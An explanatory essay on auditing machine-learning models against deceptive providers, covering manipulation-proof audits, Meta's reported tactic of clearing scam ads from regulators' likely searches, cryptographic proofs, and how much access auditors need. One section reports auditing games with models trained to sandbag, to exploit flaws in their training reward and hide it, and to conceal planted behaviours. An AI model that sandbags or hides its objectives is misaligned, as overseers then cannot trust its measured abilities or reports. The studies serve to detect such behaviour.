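The bank could answer every query truthfully and then replace its model the next day. The auditor might repeat her old queries, so the new model has to give the same answers to them, but it can treat everyone else differently. Yan and Zhang introduced the manipulation-proof audit in 2022 to deal with this problem, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). The auditor considers every model of the agreed type that fits the answers she received, and compares the largest demographic parity gap among them with the smallest. If the two differ by less than a chosen limit, the audit is manipulation-proof, because no switch between these models could change the gap by more than that limit.

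Such an audit can be easy if the model is simple. Say the auditor knows that the bank lends to everyone above a certain income, which it has set somewhere between £0 and £100,000 in steps of £100. She asks about an income of £50,000, then about £25,000 or £75,000 depending on the answer, and so on. After ten queries she knows the threshold, and the bank can't move it without contradicting one of its answers. If she asked about ten random incomes instead, the bank could still move the threshold within a range of about £17,000 on average.

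Godinot and colleagues prove that such clever questioning is useless if the bank's model can produce any pattern of decisions whatsoever. An answer about one person then implies nothing about anyone else. The bank could approve all the unaudited members of a group or refuse them all, so the group's approval rate can vary by the share of its members that the auditor didn't check. Adding up the two groups gives

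range of possible gaps = 2 − audited share of group A − audited share of group B

The gap is positive if it favours group A and negative if it favours group B, so without an audit it can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2. If each group has 500 members and the auditor checks 50 of each, the range is still 1.8. The formula depends on how many members of each group she checks but not on which ones, so no strategy can narrow the range more than a random sample of the same number from each group. The formula also applies if she doesn't know what type of model the bank uses, because she can't rule out any pattern of decisions.

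Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company can widen a gap after the audit. Suppose the bank has approved 250 of the 500 people in each group, so there is no gap. If it wants to favour group A afterwards, it will approve the 250 members of group A whom it refused and refuse the 250 members of group B whom it approved. These are the N = 500 decisions worth altering. Each alteration widens the gap by 1 divided by the size of that person's group, which is at least 1/s_max, where s_max is the size of the larger group. An auditor who checks B people can block at most B alterations, so at least N − B remain:

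possible increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s_max

With 100 audited people, this is (500 − 100)/500 = 0.8. For instance, if the auditor checked 50 refused members of group A and 50 approved members of group B, the bank could still approve 450 people from group A and only 50 from group B, giving approval rates of 90 and 10 percent.

Even this result overstates what the auditor can achieve, because it assumes she knows before the audit which decisions the bank would like to alter. A random sample of 100 people contains on average only 50 of those decisions, which leaves a possible gap of 0.9. To limit the gap to 0.05, she would have to audit 475 of the 1,000 people if she knew which ones to choose, and about 950 if she chose them at random.

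This is consistent with the finding that no strategy beats random sampling. A perfect choice reduces the largest possible gap against group B from 0.9 to 0.8, but the bank could still refuse everyone in group A and approve everyone in group B. The possible gap therefore ranges from −1 to 0.8, which is as wide as the range of −0.9 to 0.9 with the random sample.

The perfectly chosen sample also misrepresents the bank. The bank treats the groups equally, but in the sample nobody from group A got a loan and everyone from group B did. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor whose sample has to reflect the true gap. If half the sample comes from each group and the sample's gap has to be within five points of the true one, the possible increase rises from 0.8 to 0.895. An auditor who wants an accurate estimate of the current gap must accept slightly less protection against later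 changes to the model.

### Meta and the Japanese ad searches

The bank in these examples behaves well only where the auditor looks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reportedly used a similar tactic in Japan in 2024. According to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted, Japanese regulators were concerned about scam ads, and Meta feared they would make it verify all its advertisers' identities. The regulators were searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads, to see how well the company was dealing with the problem.

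Internal documents show that Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most often. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One document described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end of the campaign, staff had found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta later added the tactic to its plans for other countries, including the United States, India and Brazil.

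Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman said that the company also removed the ads from its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer scam ads overall. If so, the search results were accurate, because the ads that regulators couldn't find were gone. But the searches were no longer a fair sample of Meta's ads. They showed regulators that Meta had dealt with the ads they were looking for, but very little about the rest. Searches that Meta couldn't predict would have been better evidence.

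The regulators' searches also didn't reveal the tactic. It became public because Reuters obtained internal documents.

### How realistic is the worst case?

The mathematical results assume a provider that can alter any decision, and many real models don't allow this. Godinot and colleagues trained linear models, small neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model with 500 settings on three datasets, and audited a random tenth of the people in each. On the two larger datasets, linear models and neural networks left hardly any room for manipulation. On data about students and incomes, the most flexible models came close to the maximum range of 2.

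The settings that gave the most accurate predictions usually left little room for manipulation on the larger datasets. An honest provider may therefore end up with an auditable model just by trying to build an accurate one. But a dishonest provider could choose the settings that left the most room, which in most cases lowered the best achievable accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Godinot and colleagues conclude from this that a provider gives up very little by evading an audit. That conclusion seems too strong, because they measured the most accurate model available under those settings, and the provider would have to switch to a different, discriminatory model to use the room it had gained. A bank that approved 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of an equally creditworthy group would make many bad loans and turn away many good customers. Its losses would depend on how much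 it wanted to discriminate, and may be small for a gap of ten percentage points in approval rates even though they would be large for a gap of 80.

Verma and colleagues also searched for the most biased logistic regression or neural network that agreed with the audited answers. Its gap was consistently smaller than their formula allows for an unrestricted company. On the reoffending data, auditing more than about 50 people left logistic regression with very little room to hide bias. Choosing people close to the line between approval and refusal worked better than random sampling, especially for neural networks. The choice of whom to audit can therefore matter for the models that companies actually use, even though it can't help against an unrestricted company.

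These restrictions protect the auditor only if the provider follows them. A bank could declare that it uses logistic regression but add a list of exceptions that overrides the model for certain people. An auditor who can only send queries has to trust the bank's claim about the type of model. If she doesn't, she can't rely on the restrictions, and the worst case applies again.

The formulas also treat the population as a fixed list of people. A bank's future applicants will mostly be people the auditor never tested, so a promise to keep the old answers may protect almost nobody. But the bank can't decide in advance about each person it has never seen, so it needs a general rule. A rule that discriminates widely will also discriminate against new test applicants. If the auditor returns with different applicants, the bank has to pass again or start giving false answers. Verma and colleagues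 cover only a single audit and leave repeated audits to future research.

Fines can also deter providers from cheating. A bank that cares only about money won't cheat if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is larger than the gain. With the 20 check queries from the first example, the fine would have to be more than ten times the gain to deter the two false answers, but only about 1.6 times the gain to deter the 20 false answers.

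Meta's conduct in Taiwan suggests that large penalties can work. Taiwanese regulators threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits there, and the company verified its advertisers. It decided against verifying advertisers worldwide, which it expected to cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. In December 2026, the European Commission reported finding "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on Facebook and Instagram (CNA, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026). The finding is preliminary (Abdullahi, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026), and the Commission called for better advertiser verification.

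Providers probably run a greater risk of punishment for giving false answers than for changing their model. A bank will struggle to find an innocent explanation for reporting approvals for people it had refused, but if it replaced its model after the audit, it can say that it retrained the model on newer data, and this will often be true. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. An audit's results describe only the model that the auditor tested, whatever the reason for a change.

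## How can an auditor make sure the audited model is the one in use?

A bank can connect its special interface for auditors to a fairer model than the one that decides on real loans. An auditor can check for this without the bank's help by comparing the interface's answers with the decisions real applicants receive. If the law makes the bank cooperate, she can also hide her queries from the bank or demand a mathematical proof of which model it ran.

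### Comparing the answers with real decisions

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that an auditor with only one source can't detect careful lies. They propose adding a trusted second source, a record of real decisions that the provider can't alter for the audit. The auditor submits her queries to the special interface and records the answers. She then collects a smaller number of real decisions, for instance from the website that customers use, and counts how many don't match the answers. She calls the provider unfair if its answers break the fairness rule, and manipulative if there are too many mismatches. A regulator can then treat the two offences differently.

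If both sources contain the same information, a single mismatch is enough to raise the alarm. Often they don't. In the paper's hiring example, the audit interface has a field for gender, but the real portal receives only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. A simple rule about the name's last letter is right for 94.2 percent of the French names in the study. Because of the wrong guesses, even an honest provider produces some mismatches:

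expected share of mismatches = γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

Here p is the accuracy of the matching and γ is the share of false answers. With 127 comparisons and the name rule, an honest provider produces about seven mismatches on average, and 13 or more only 3 percent of the time, so the auditor can treat 13 or more as evidence of manipulation. If 5 percent of the answers are false, she will find that many slightly more than half the time.

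The auditor should not rely on the provider's own figure for how accurate the matching is. A bank that falsifies 5 percent of its answers could claim that the name rule is right only 90 percent of the time. She would then expect about 13 mismatches from an honest bank and find nothing suspicious. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that she estimate the accuracy from independent sources, such as a national census.

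In a test on UCI Adult, a census dataset, a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 gave women a favourable result only 24 percent as often as men. The simulated provider changed about 32 percent of the women's unfavourable results to favourable ones, which raised the ratio to the four-fifths threshold. With 127 cross-checks among 750 queries, the auditor had a reported 70 percent probability of detecting this. The paper's formula gives almost 100 percent for these numbers. One possible reason for the difference is that the formula treats every cross-check as a chance to find a false answer, although the provider changed only women's results.

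Smaller lies are harder to find. If the provider changes only refusals in the disadvantaged group, the share it has to change to satisfy the four-fifths rule is

share of refusals to change = (0.8 − r) / (1/a − r)

where r is the true ratio of the two approval rates and a is the favoured group's approval rate. (The version printed in the paper gives a negative share for every possible approval rate, because it puts the threshold in place of r. The version here follows from the same derivation, leaving out sampling error.) The bank that approved 60 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B has a ratio of 0.7, so it needs to change 10.3 percent of group B's refusals, or 6 out of 58.

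These six false answers are 2 percent of the 300 in the audit, and 127 random cross-checks would expose the bank just 16 percent of the time. The auditor does better if she checks only the 48 members of group B whom the bank claims to have approved, since all the false approvals are among them. If the matching is equally accurate for these people, her chance of detecting the manipulation rises to 72 percent.

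The method fails if the provider recognises the auditor when she uses the ordinary website. She can make this harder by changing her internet address and imitating normal users. A bank poses a more basic problem because its website doesn't show her its decisions about other people. She would have to submit test applications or persuade applicants to share their decision letters.

### Comparing the answers with the right ones

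An auditor who has no record of real decisions may still know what the right decisions would have been. For example, she may know which of 1,000 past borrowers repaid their loans. If a bank's answers about these people contain many more errors than a good model would make, the bank may have changed its answers to look fair. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) worked out when this test succeeds.

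The auditor has to keep her data secret. If the bank knows which answers she considers right and how many errors she allows, it can choose answers that pass both the fairness test and the error test. If it doesn't know, its best strategy is to change as few answers as possible. The paper also proves that the auditor cannot detect this strategy if the right answers are perfectly fair, because making the bank's answers fairer then does not move them further from the right ones.

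Even with secret data, the bank can hide part of the demographic parity gap if the auditor allows more errors than the bank's model really makes. Suppose the model is wrong about 150 of the 1,000 borrowers and the auditor allows 200 errors, because some honest models make that many. The bank can then change at least 50 answers. If each group has 500 members, changing 50 answers hides ten percentage points of the gap. If the task were easier and honest models differed by only ten errors, the bank could be sure of hiding only two points.

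The experiments showed the same pattern. The researchers used census data to predict who was employed and celebrity photographs to predict features such as a smile, and let the auditor submit 100 to 5,000 queries. Without a limit on errors, a provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. With a limit, the gap it could hide in predicting smiles, which models recognise with similar accuracy, shrank to zero as the auditor sent more queries. In the other cases they plotted, the provider could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor sent.

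### Pooling queries from ordinary users

A provider will find audit queries hardest to recognise when they come from its ordinary customers. Hospitals or employers that use the same language model could each test it on their own cases, but most have too few cases, or their cases come from an unusual population. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) found that auditors who combine their work get substantially more accurate results from the same number of queries. Agreeing on the queries in advance can give worse results than letting each auditor choose her own.

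*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors can pool their results without revealing patients' records or job applications. Each auditor reports how many cases they submitted from each of two groups and how many in each group received a positive result. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups' rates of positive results as if one auditor had submitted every case. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps would not, because some auditors have very few cases from one of the groups.

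This arrangement is vulnerable because a participant may be working for the provider. In one test, a language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) flagged as toxic 21 percent of comments that mentioned Christians and 44 percent of those that mentioned Muslims. Twenty honest auditors would have found this 23-point gap, but two dishonest participants who invented their numbers were enough to bring the measured gap below the five-point limit. The honest auditors couldn't simply discard unusual reports, because some of their own were just as unusual.

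Biswas and colleagues therefore spread the audit over up to 150 rounds of 300 queries per participant, and compare each participant's new numbers with her own earlier ones. An honest auditor draws from the same collection of cases every time, so her numbers should vary only by chance. A dishonest one who keeps adjusting her numbers to cancel the others' will vary more. The weight of each new report is

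weight = 1 / (1 + S)²

where S is its largest deviation from the participant's past reports, in standard deviations, with a maximum of 8. Someone who reported positive results for half of one group in the first round and for all 150 members in the second would deviate by about 12 standard deviations, so her second report would count for only 1/81 of its face value.

On a dataset of short biographies, with 20 honest participants and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, this reduced the pass rate of unfair models from 97 to 3 percent. The only unfair model that still passed was only slightly over the limit. It passed 20 percent of audits when 19 participants were dishonest.

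These results assume that dishonest participants don't cooperate with one another and that they keep changing their numbers. A participant who reported the same invented numbers every round would receive a weight close to 1, whereas an honest one whose numbers deviated by one standard deviation would receive only 1/4. Biswas and colleagues reply that a consistent liar can't adapt to what the honest auditors report. But a participant who learns from the provider which group the model disfavours may not need to adapt, so this seems a serious gap in the defence.

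### Hiding the queries

A regulator who can impose conditions on the provider could also use the method proposed in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The two sides agree on a large set of cases, and the provider answers all of them. The provider then sends the auditor a short code computed from its answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval. She sends an encrypted request, the provider combines it with its whole list of answers, and she decrypts the result. The provider never learns which answers she read, and she learns nothing about the others.

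Because the provider doesn't know which cases count, it has to make the whole set look fair, with a margin in case the sample turns out less fair than the set. The paper proves that it will pass with probability 1 − δ if it falsifies this many answers:

(true gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

Here n is the size of the smaller group in the sample, and N is its size in the whole set. An ordinary audit has no margin and uses n in place of N.

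In the reoffending data, the gap between the racial groups was 16.4 points, and the researchers assumed a tolerance of 8.2. To pass an ordinary audit of 1,389 people, the provider needs 39 false answers, or 2.8 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of passing an audit with hidden queries, it needs a margin of 11.3 points, according to the formula. This is more than the tolerance, so the researchers assumed instead that the provider would remove the gap completely, which takes 156 false answers out of 2,778, or 5.6 percent. If the auditor has 50 check queries whose real answers she knows, her chance of catching the provider rises from 68 percent in the ordinary audit to 90 percent in the one with hidden queries. For gender in the credit-card data it rises from 20 to 36 percent, but for hate speech only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

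The real improvement is probably smaller, because the formula gives a number of false answers that is certain to be enough, and fewer may suffice. By a standard approximation of the sampling error, about 94 false answers would give the provider an 80 percent chance of passing in the reoffending data, and the auditor would catch it about 75 percent of the time. A provider satisfied with an even chance of passing could falsify 78 answers, or 2.8 percent of the set, so its risk of being caught by the check queries would be no higher than in an ordinary audit.

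Hiding the queries takes little time. Retrieving an answer takes about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold roughly a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each. With an 8-gibibyte database, it takes 3.6 seconds. The provider also has to run its model on the whole set but doesn't have to change the model.

Because the provider knows the large set, it can use a fair model for every case in the set and another model for its customers. Only the check queries can reveal this. The paper suggests that a provider could instead run its model on encrypted inputs, which would remove the need for a shared set but take far more computation.

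### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can also tie the bank to one model. The bank publishes a short code, called a commitment, computed from its model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the bank can't find other weights that produce the same code. The bank can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show others that a statement about those weights is true without revealing them. For example, it could prove that the committed model refused a particular applicant, or that the model treats two groups alike.

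*ExpProof* applies this to explanations from LIME. The bank commits to its model once, then sends each applicant her decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. To stop the bank from rerunning LIME until it gets an explanation it likes, the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers determine the altered copies. In tests on neural networks with the standard version of LIME, a proof took at most 90 seconds to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. That delay would hardly matter for a loan decision, but it would matter for choosing an online advertisement.

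Proofs of fairness have recently become possible for much larger models. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *FairZK* a proof for a model with 47 million parameters that took 343 seconds, whereas earlier systems could handle only hundreds to thousands of parameters. They derive the model's fairness from its weights and aggregate information about the inputs, instead of running it on test cases. This stops the bank from choosing favourable test cases, but the auditor still has to make sure that the aggregate information describes real applicants.

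*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) shows how a provider can prove a related property, that no small change to a given input can alter the model's decision. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the provider needs five minutes to produce the proof and the auditor needs ten seconds to check it. The method saves time by letting the provider run the searches that take the most computation outside the proof and prove only that their results are correct. Language models are much larger. The one that flagged the toxic comments has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 150 times as many as the largest model in *FairZK*.

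*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes ZkAudit, a 2024 protocol by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues for audits that reveal neither the model nor the data, and a 2025 system by Franzese and colleagues that checks fairness on the cases a model receives while in use. The second system's check is closer to what an auditor wants to know than a test before the model's release. FairProof is another cryptographic system for making sure a provider answers honestly, but *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes such methods as intrusive and says they have not yet been adopted.

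An explanation can be uninformative even when the proof is valid. The refused applicant in the first example scored 70 points and needed 100. Suppose LIME is given only the bank's decision to approve or refuse each altered copy, and the copies differ from her by at most £5,000 of income, £2,000 of debt and one year at her address. The best of them scores 91, so the bank refuses them all. LIME then reports that none of the inputs matters, and the bank can prove that it calculated this correctly. *ExpProof* acknowledges that explanations are "vacuous" in such cases, and offers a version that first finds a similar case with the opposite decision and explains the model there.

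That version doesn't help if the provider chose its model because of the explanations it produces, as the lender did when it replaced the favoured district with the main branch. A proof would confirm that the lender had honestly computed an explanation that omits the district, and might make the applicant less likely to question that explanation.

### Secure hardware

A secure chip can replace the mathematical proof. It runs the model in an area that the computer's owner can't tamper with and signs a statement of which program produced the result. The provider then doesn't have to produce a proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The provider also has to run its model on machines with such a chip, which *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes as a practical obstacle for many regulators.

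Neither a proof nor a signed statement shows that the bank acted on the result. The bank could commit to a fair model, prove that it is fair, and then use a different model for real loan decisions. It could also enter a false income for an applicant or let an employee overrule the model. Publishing the commitment prevents the model swap only if every real decision comes with a proof and someone checks it.

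The auditor can do this by collecting letters from real applicants. If the bank uses another model for 5 percent of its decisions, 59 randomly chosen letters give her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one without a valid proof. She doesn't have to guess anyone's gender or allow for mismatches, because an honest bank can produce a valid proof for every letter. The applicants can also check that the bank used their correct income and debt, which the auditor may have no other way to check.

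## How much access does an auditor need?

Even an auditor who is certain she is querying the bank's real model sees only its answers. She may also need to examine its internal computations, its training data or the bank's records of past decisions, depending on what she is trying to find out.

### What each level of access shows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change in an input or weight would change the output. It also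 lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further on examples she chooses). Outside-the-box access covers how the provider built and uses the model, including training data, code, documents and internal test results.

White-box access includes the other two kinds of access to the model, but outside-the-box access is separate, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. A bank could hand over its model's weights and keep its training data secret. Researchers also use "grey-box" in different ways, so a reader can't tell from the term alone what an auditor saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts some fine-tuning as grey-box access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to the logs and prompts of a company that uses somebody else's model.

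| Access | What the auditor can establish | What still rests on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the model answers the inputs she tried | That this model makes the real decisions |
| Grey-box | How close the model came to giving another answer | That this model makes the real decisions |
| White-box | How the model responds to the strongest known attacks, and what it can do after fine-tuning | That these are the weights in use, and how the provider arrived at them |
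| Training data, code and documents | What the model learned from, why the provider chose this design and which faults it knew about | That the files are complete and belong to this model |
| Production logs | How the system treated real people | That the logs are complete and unaltered |
| Rerunning the training | That this code and these data produce this model, and what changes without a certain input | How many other models the provider trained and rejected |

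Production logs record the inputs and outputs of a system in real use. They let an auditor compare approval rates among all of a bank's applicants, but the bank keeps the logs and could delete entries. The auditor can check the logs against letters that applicants show her.

Rerunning the training is practical for a small loan model. If the auditor has the code, the data and the random seed, she can retrain the model and compare the weights. She can also retrain it without a disputed input. A full rerun for a frontier model would take far too much computing for almost any auditor. Examining checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training, takes less computing and can show when a behaviour appeared.

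Even an exact rerun wouldn't reveal which other models the bank had trained and rejected. The bank's records of its experiments might.

### Two views of what an audit is for

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs matter, because she can try only a tiny fraction of them. She will probably miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. If one prompt in a million makes a model misbehave, she needs about three million random prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure. With white-box access, she can use the model's gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models in 2023, came from running such a search on an open model and then using the resulting prompts on them. An auditor without white-box access can do the same,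 but the prompts may not work on the model she is auditing.

An auditor who can only query a language model also can't tell what a refusal means. The model may lack the dangerous knowledge, its developers may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid refusal training, so a model that refuses may still have the knowledge.

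Outside-the-box access can reveal problems in the training data itself. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can also focus on different ones.

Casper and colleagues add that queries can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none. Their example is a language model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user had called herself conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to her politics. But a capable model's activations probably do encode something so obvious, and then the test is inconclusive. Such tests also depend on the reliability of the methods for reading activations.

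Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected this case a few weeks later in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. She says an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, such as a health-care algorithm treating Black patients badly. Finding the cause is a job for the engineers who will fix it, and an auditor who also did that work would have a reason to find problems she could be paid to fix. O'Neil doesn't care how a system reaches its decisions if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

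Her audits use records of past decisions, which are a form of outside-the-box access, so they aren't black-box in Casper and colleagues' sense. She gets the records from companies that cooperate or through regulators that require companies to provide them. Her method is stronger than sending queries because the records describe real decisions, but the provider may have altered the records.

The two sides disagree mainly because they audit different things. O'Neil looks for a specific harm in a specific use of a system. An auditor could measure the 18-point gap in approval rates at the bank discussed earlier without knowing anything about its model. A fault that affected one applicant in a million would hardly change the audit's conclusion.

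Casper and colleagues focus mostly on general-purpose models, for which nobody has a complete list of possible harms. Before release, there are no records of how the model treated the public, and O'Neil's method can't find a harm that hasn't happened yet. If a model received 100 million prompts a day, a fault that occurs once in a million prompts would occur 100 times a day. Even one occurrence may be too many for some harms, such as help with a biological weapon.

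Both sides generalise too far. Casper and colleagues warn that a system may pass statistical tests while its "underlying reasoning" is biased. If the law concerns only approval rates, it isn't clear that an auditor needs to examine that reasoning. But if the law bars a bank from considering national origin at all, equal approval rates don't prove that the bank complied, and O'Neil is wrong to disregard the reasoning.

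Under either view, auditors still need to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, because it provides evidence about the specific system and not just about the provider's description of it. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the provider answers the auditor's queries with the model it really uses.

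### Does more access change the result?

Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a secret flaw and others try to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

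The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a game in which the auditors received more access partway through (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team trained five versions of a language model. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. The other three were honest, but the red team had given them distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four auditors had to identify the sandbaggers.

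The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. It then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. It found the missed sandbagger when training on a single correct example sharply improved that model's test results. But it still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

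The extra access was more useful for measuring what the models could do. Fine-tuning on one correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability may therefore not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

White-box access without fine-tuning gave mixed results. The activations correctly pointed to deception in one model, but the distracting habits also caused false alarms. The red team stood in for a provider that wants to fool its auditor, and such a provider can prepare a model for both white-box tests and queries. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only one blue team and that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to unlock than real ones.

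Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations.

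The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, without reading the audited model's activations, and raised the success rate to between 52 and 58 percent. Several white-box tools helped with the easier models, but on models trained more strongly against confessing, white-box tools did nearly four percentage points worse on average than chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

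Even these successful black-box tools require more access than an ordinary chat window provides. With one, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. With another, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. Auditors can't use either tool if the provider gives them only its public chat service.

White-box tools may help with some faults but not others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that the researchers had planted in models. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but one of them, altering activations, made it worse at finding age bias. Black-box auditing worked better the more often a model put its bias into words.

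These experiments support Casper and colleagues' case for letting auditors fine-tune a model more clearly than their case for letting auditors read its internals. They also show that an auditor can fail to make good use of access, since Sheshadri and colleagues' agent often ignored useful tools or followed false leads. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same tools.

Time limits what an auditor can do with any of these tools. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Four people working full time have 160 hours in a week, the same as the blue team had before it could fine-tune. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which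 would give the same four people 640 hours. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with less time often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The drawback of a longer evaluation is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

The code also requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large gains in ability, and white-box access when a model is a major advance or its release depends on the results. They also want developers to share information about their own tests. When METR, another organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined an OpenAI model, OpenAI confirmed that the findings didn't contradict its internal results. This confirmation was useful context, but it was a provider's statement in the sense used earlier, not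 a measurement.

### Secrets, security, privacy and cost

Providers have good reasons to limit access. A language model's output probabilities can reveal details of its size and design, and someone with the weights can copy the whole model. Evaluators may take what they learn to a competitor. An evaluator could also misuse a version without safeguards, for instance to plan a cyberattack.

Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tests on the provider's servers without being able to copy the model's weights. They call this de facto white-box access, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) treats it as a separate level of access. An auditor might still be able to reconstruct the weights from the results of certain calculations, so the provider should be able to object to a particular request, and a third party should settle any dispute.

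Auditors could also work under supervision at the provider's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities in this way. Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements, and Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them temporary accounts and recording every file they open. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already run a similar risk of leaks from their own staff, who regularly leave to work for competitors.

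Privacy matters most for logs and training data, which may contain users' conversations or applicants' debts. An auditor could write her tests using an invented dataset and a mock model, then have the provider run them on the real ones. If she receives only totals, such as the number of approvals in each group, she never sees anyone's file. But she has to trust the provider to use the real data and model, which is the problem that commitments and secure hardware are meant to solve.

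The burden of giving auditors access is mostly staff time and delayed releases. Charnock and colleagues say that standard terms and one employee to deal with evaluators would reduce it. They conclude that providers can probably manage both this burden and the security risks, since other industries do. That seems reasonable for supervised access, but they acknowledge that cryptographic methods still need to become more efficient for large models.

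### What European regulators can demand

*Frontier AI Auditing* observes that outside evaluators of frontier models usually get only the access the developer chooses to give them. Public authorities in the European Union have stronger rights. Article 74(12) of the AI Act entitles national market surveillance authorities to full access to the documentation of high-risk AI systems and to the data that providers used to train, validate and test them. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. If the lender's training data included addresses, an authority could find that the main branch served almost exactly the favoured district.

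Article 74(13) also lets an authority demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to check compliance and has exhausted tests based on data and documents or found them insufficient. An authority with both the data and the code could try to retrain the model, although neither paragraph mentions retraining or the model's weights. These provisions give no access to refused applicants or private auditors. Most of the rules these authorities would check don't apply yet, because the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

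Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets regulators demand the data they need to check whether very large online platforms and search engines comply with the act, and ask how their algorithms work. Approved researchers can get data to study risks to society, and platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data. A European regulator who suspected the tactic Meta used in Japan could therefore ask for the company's internal data on scam ads instead of searching the public Ad Library. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

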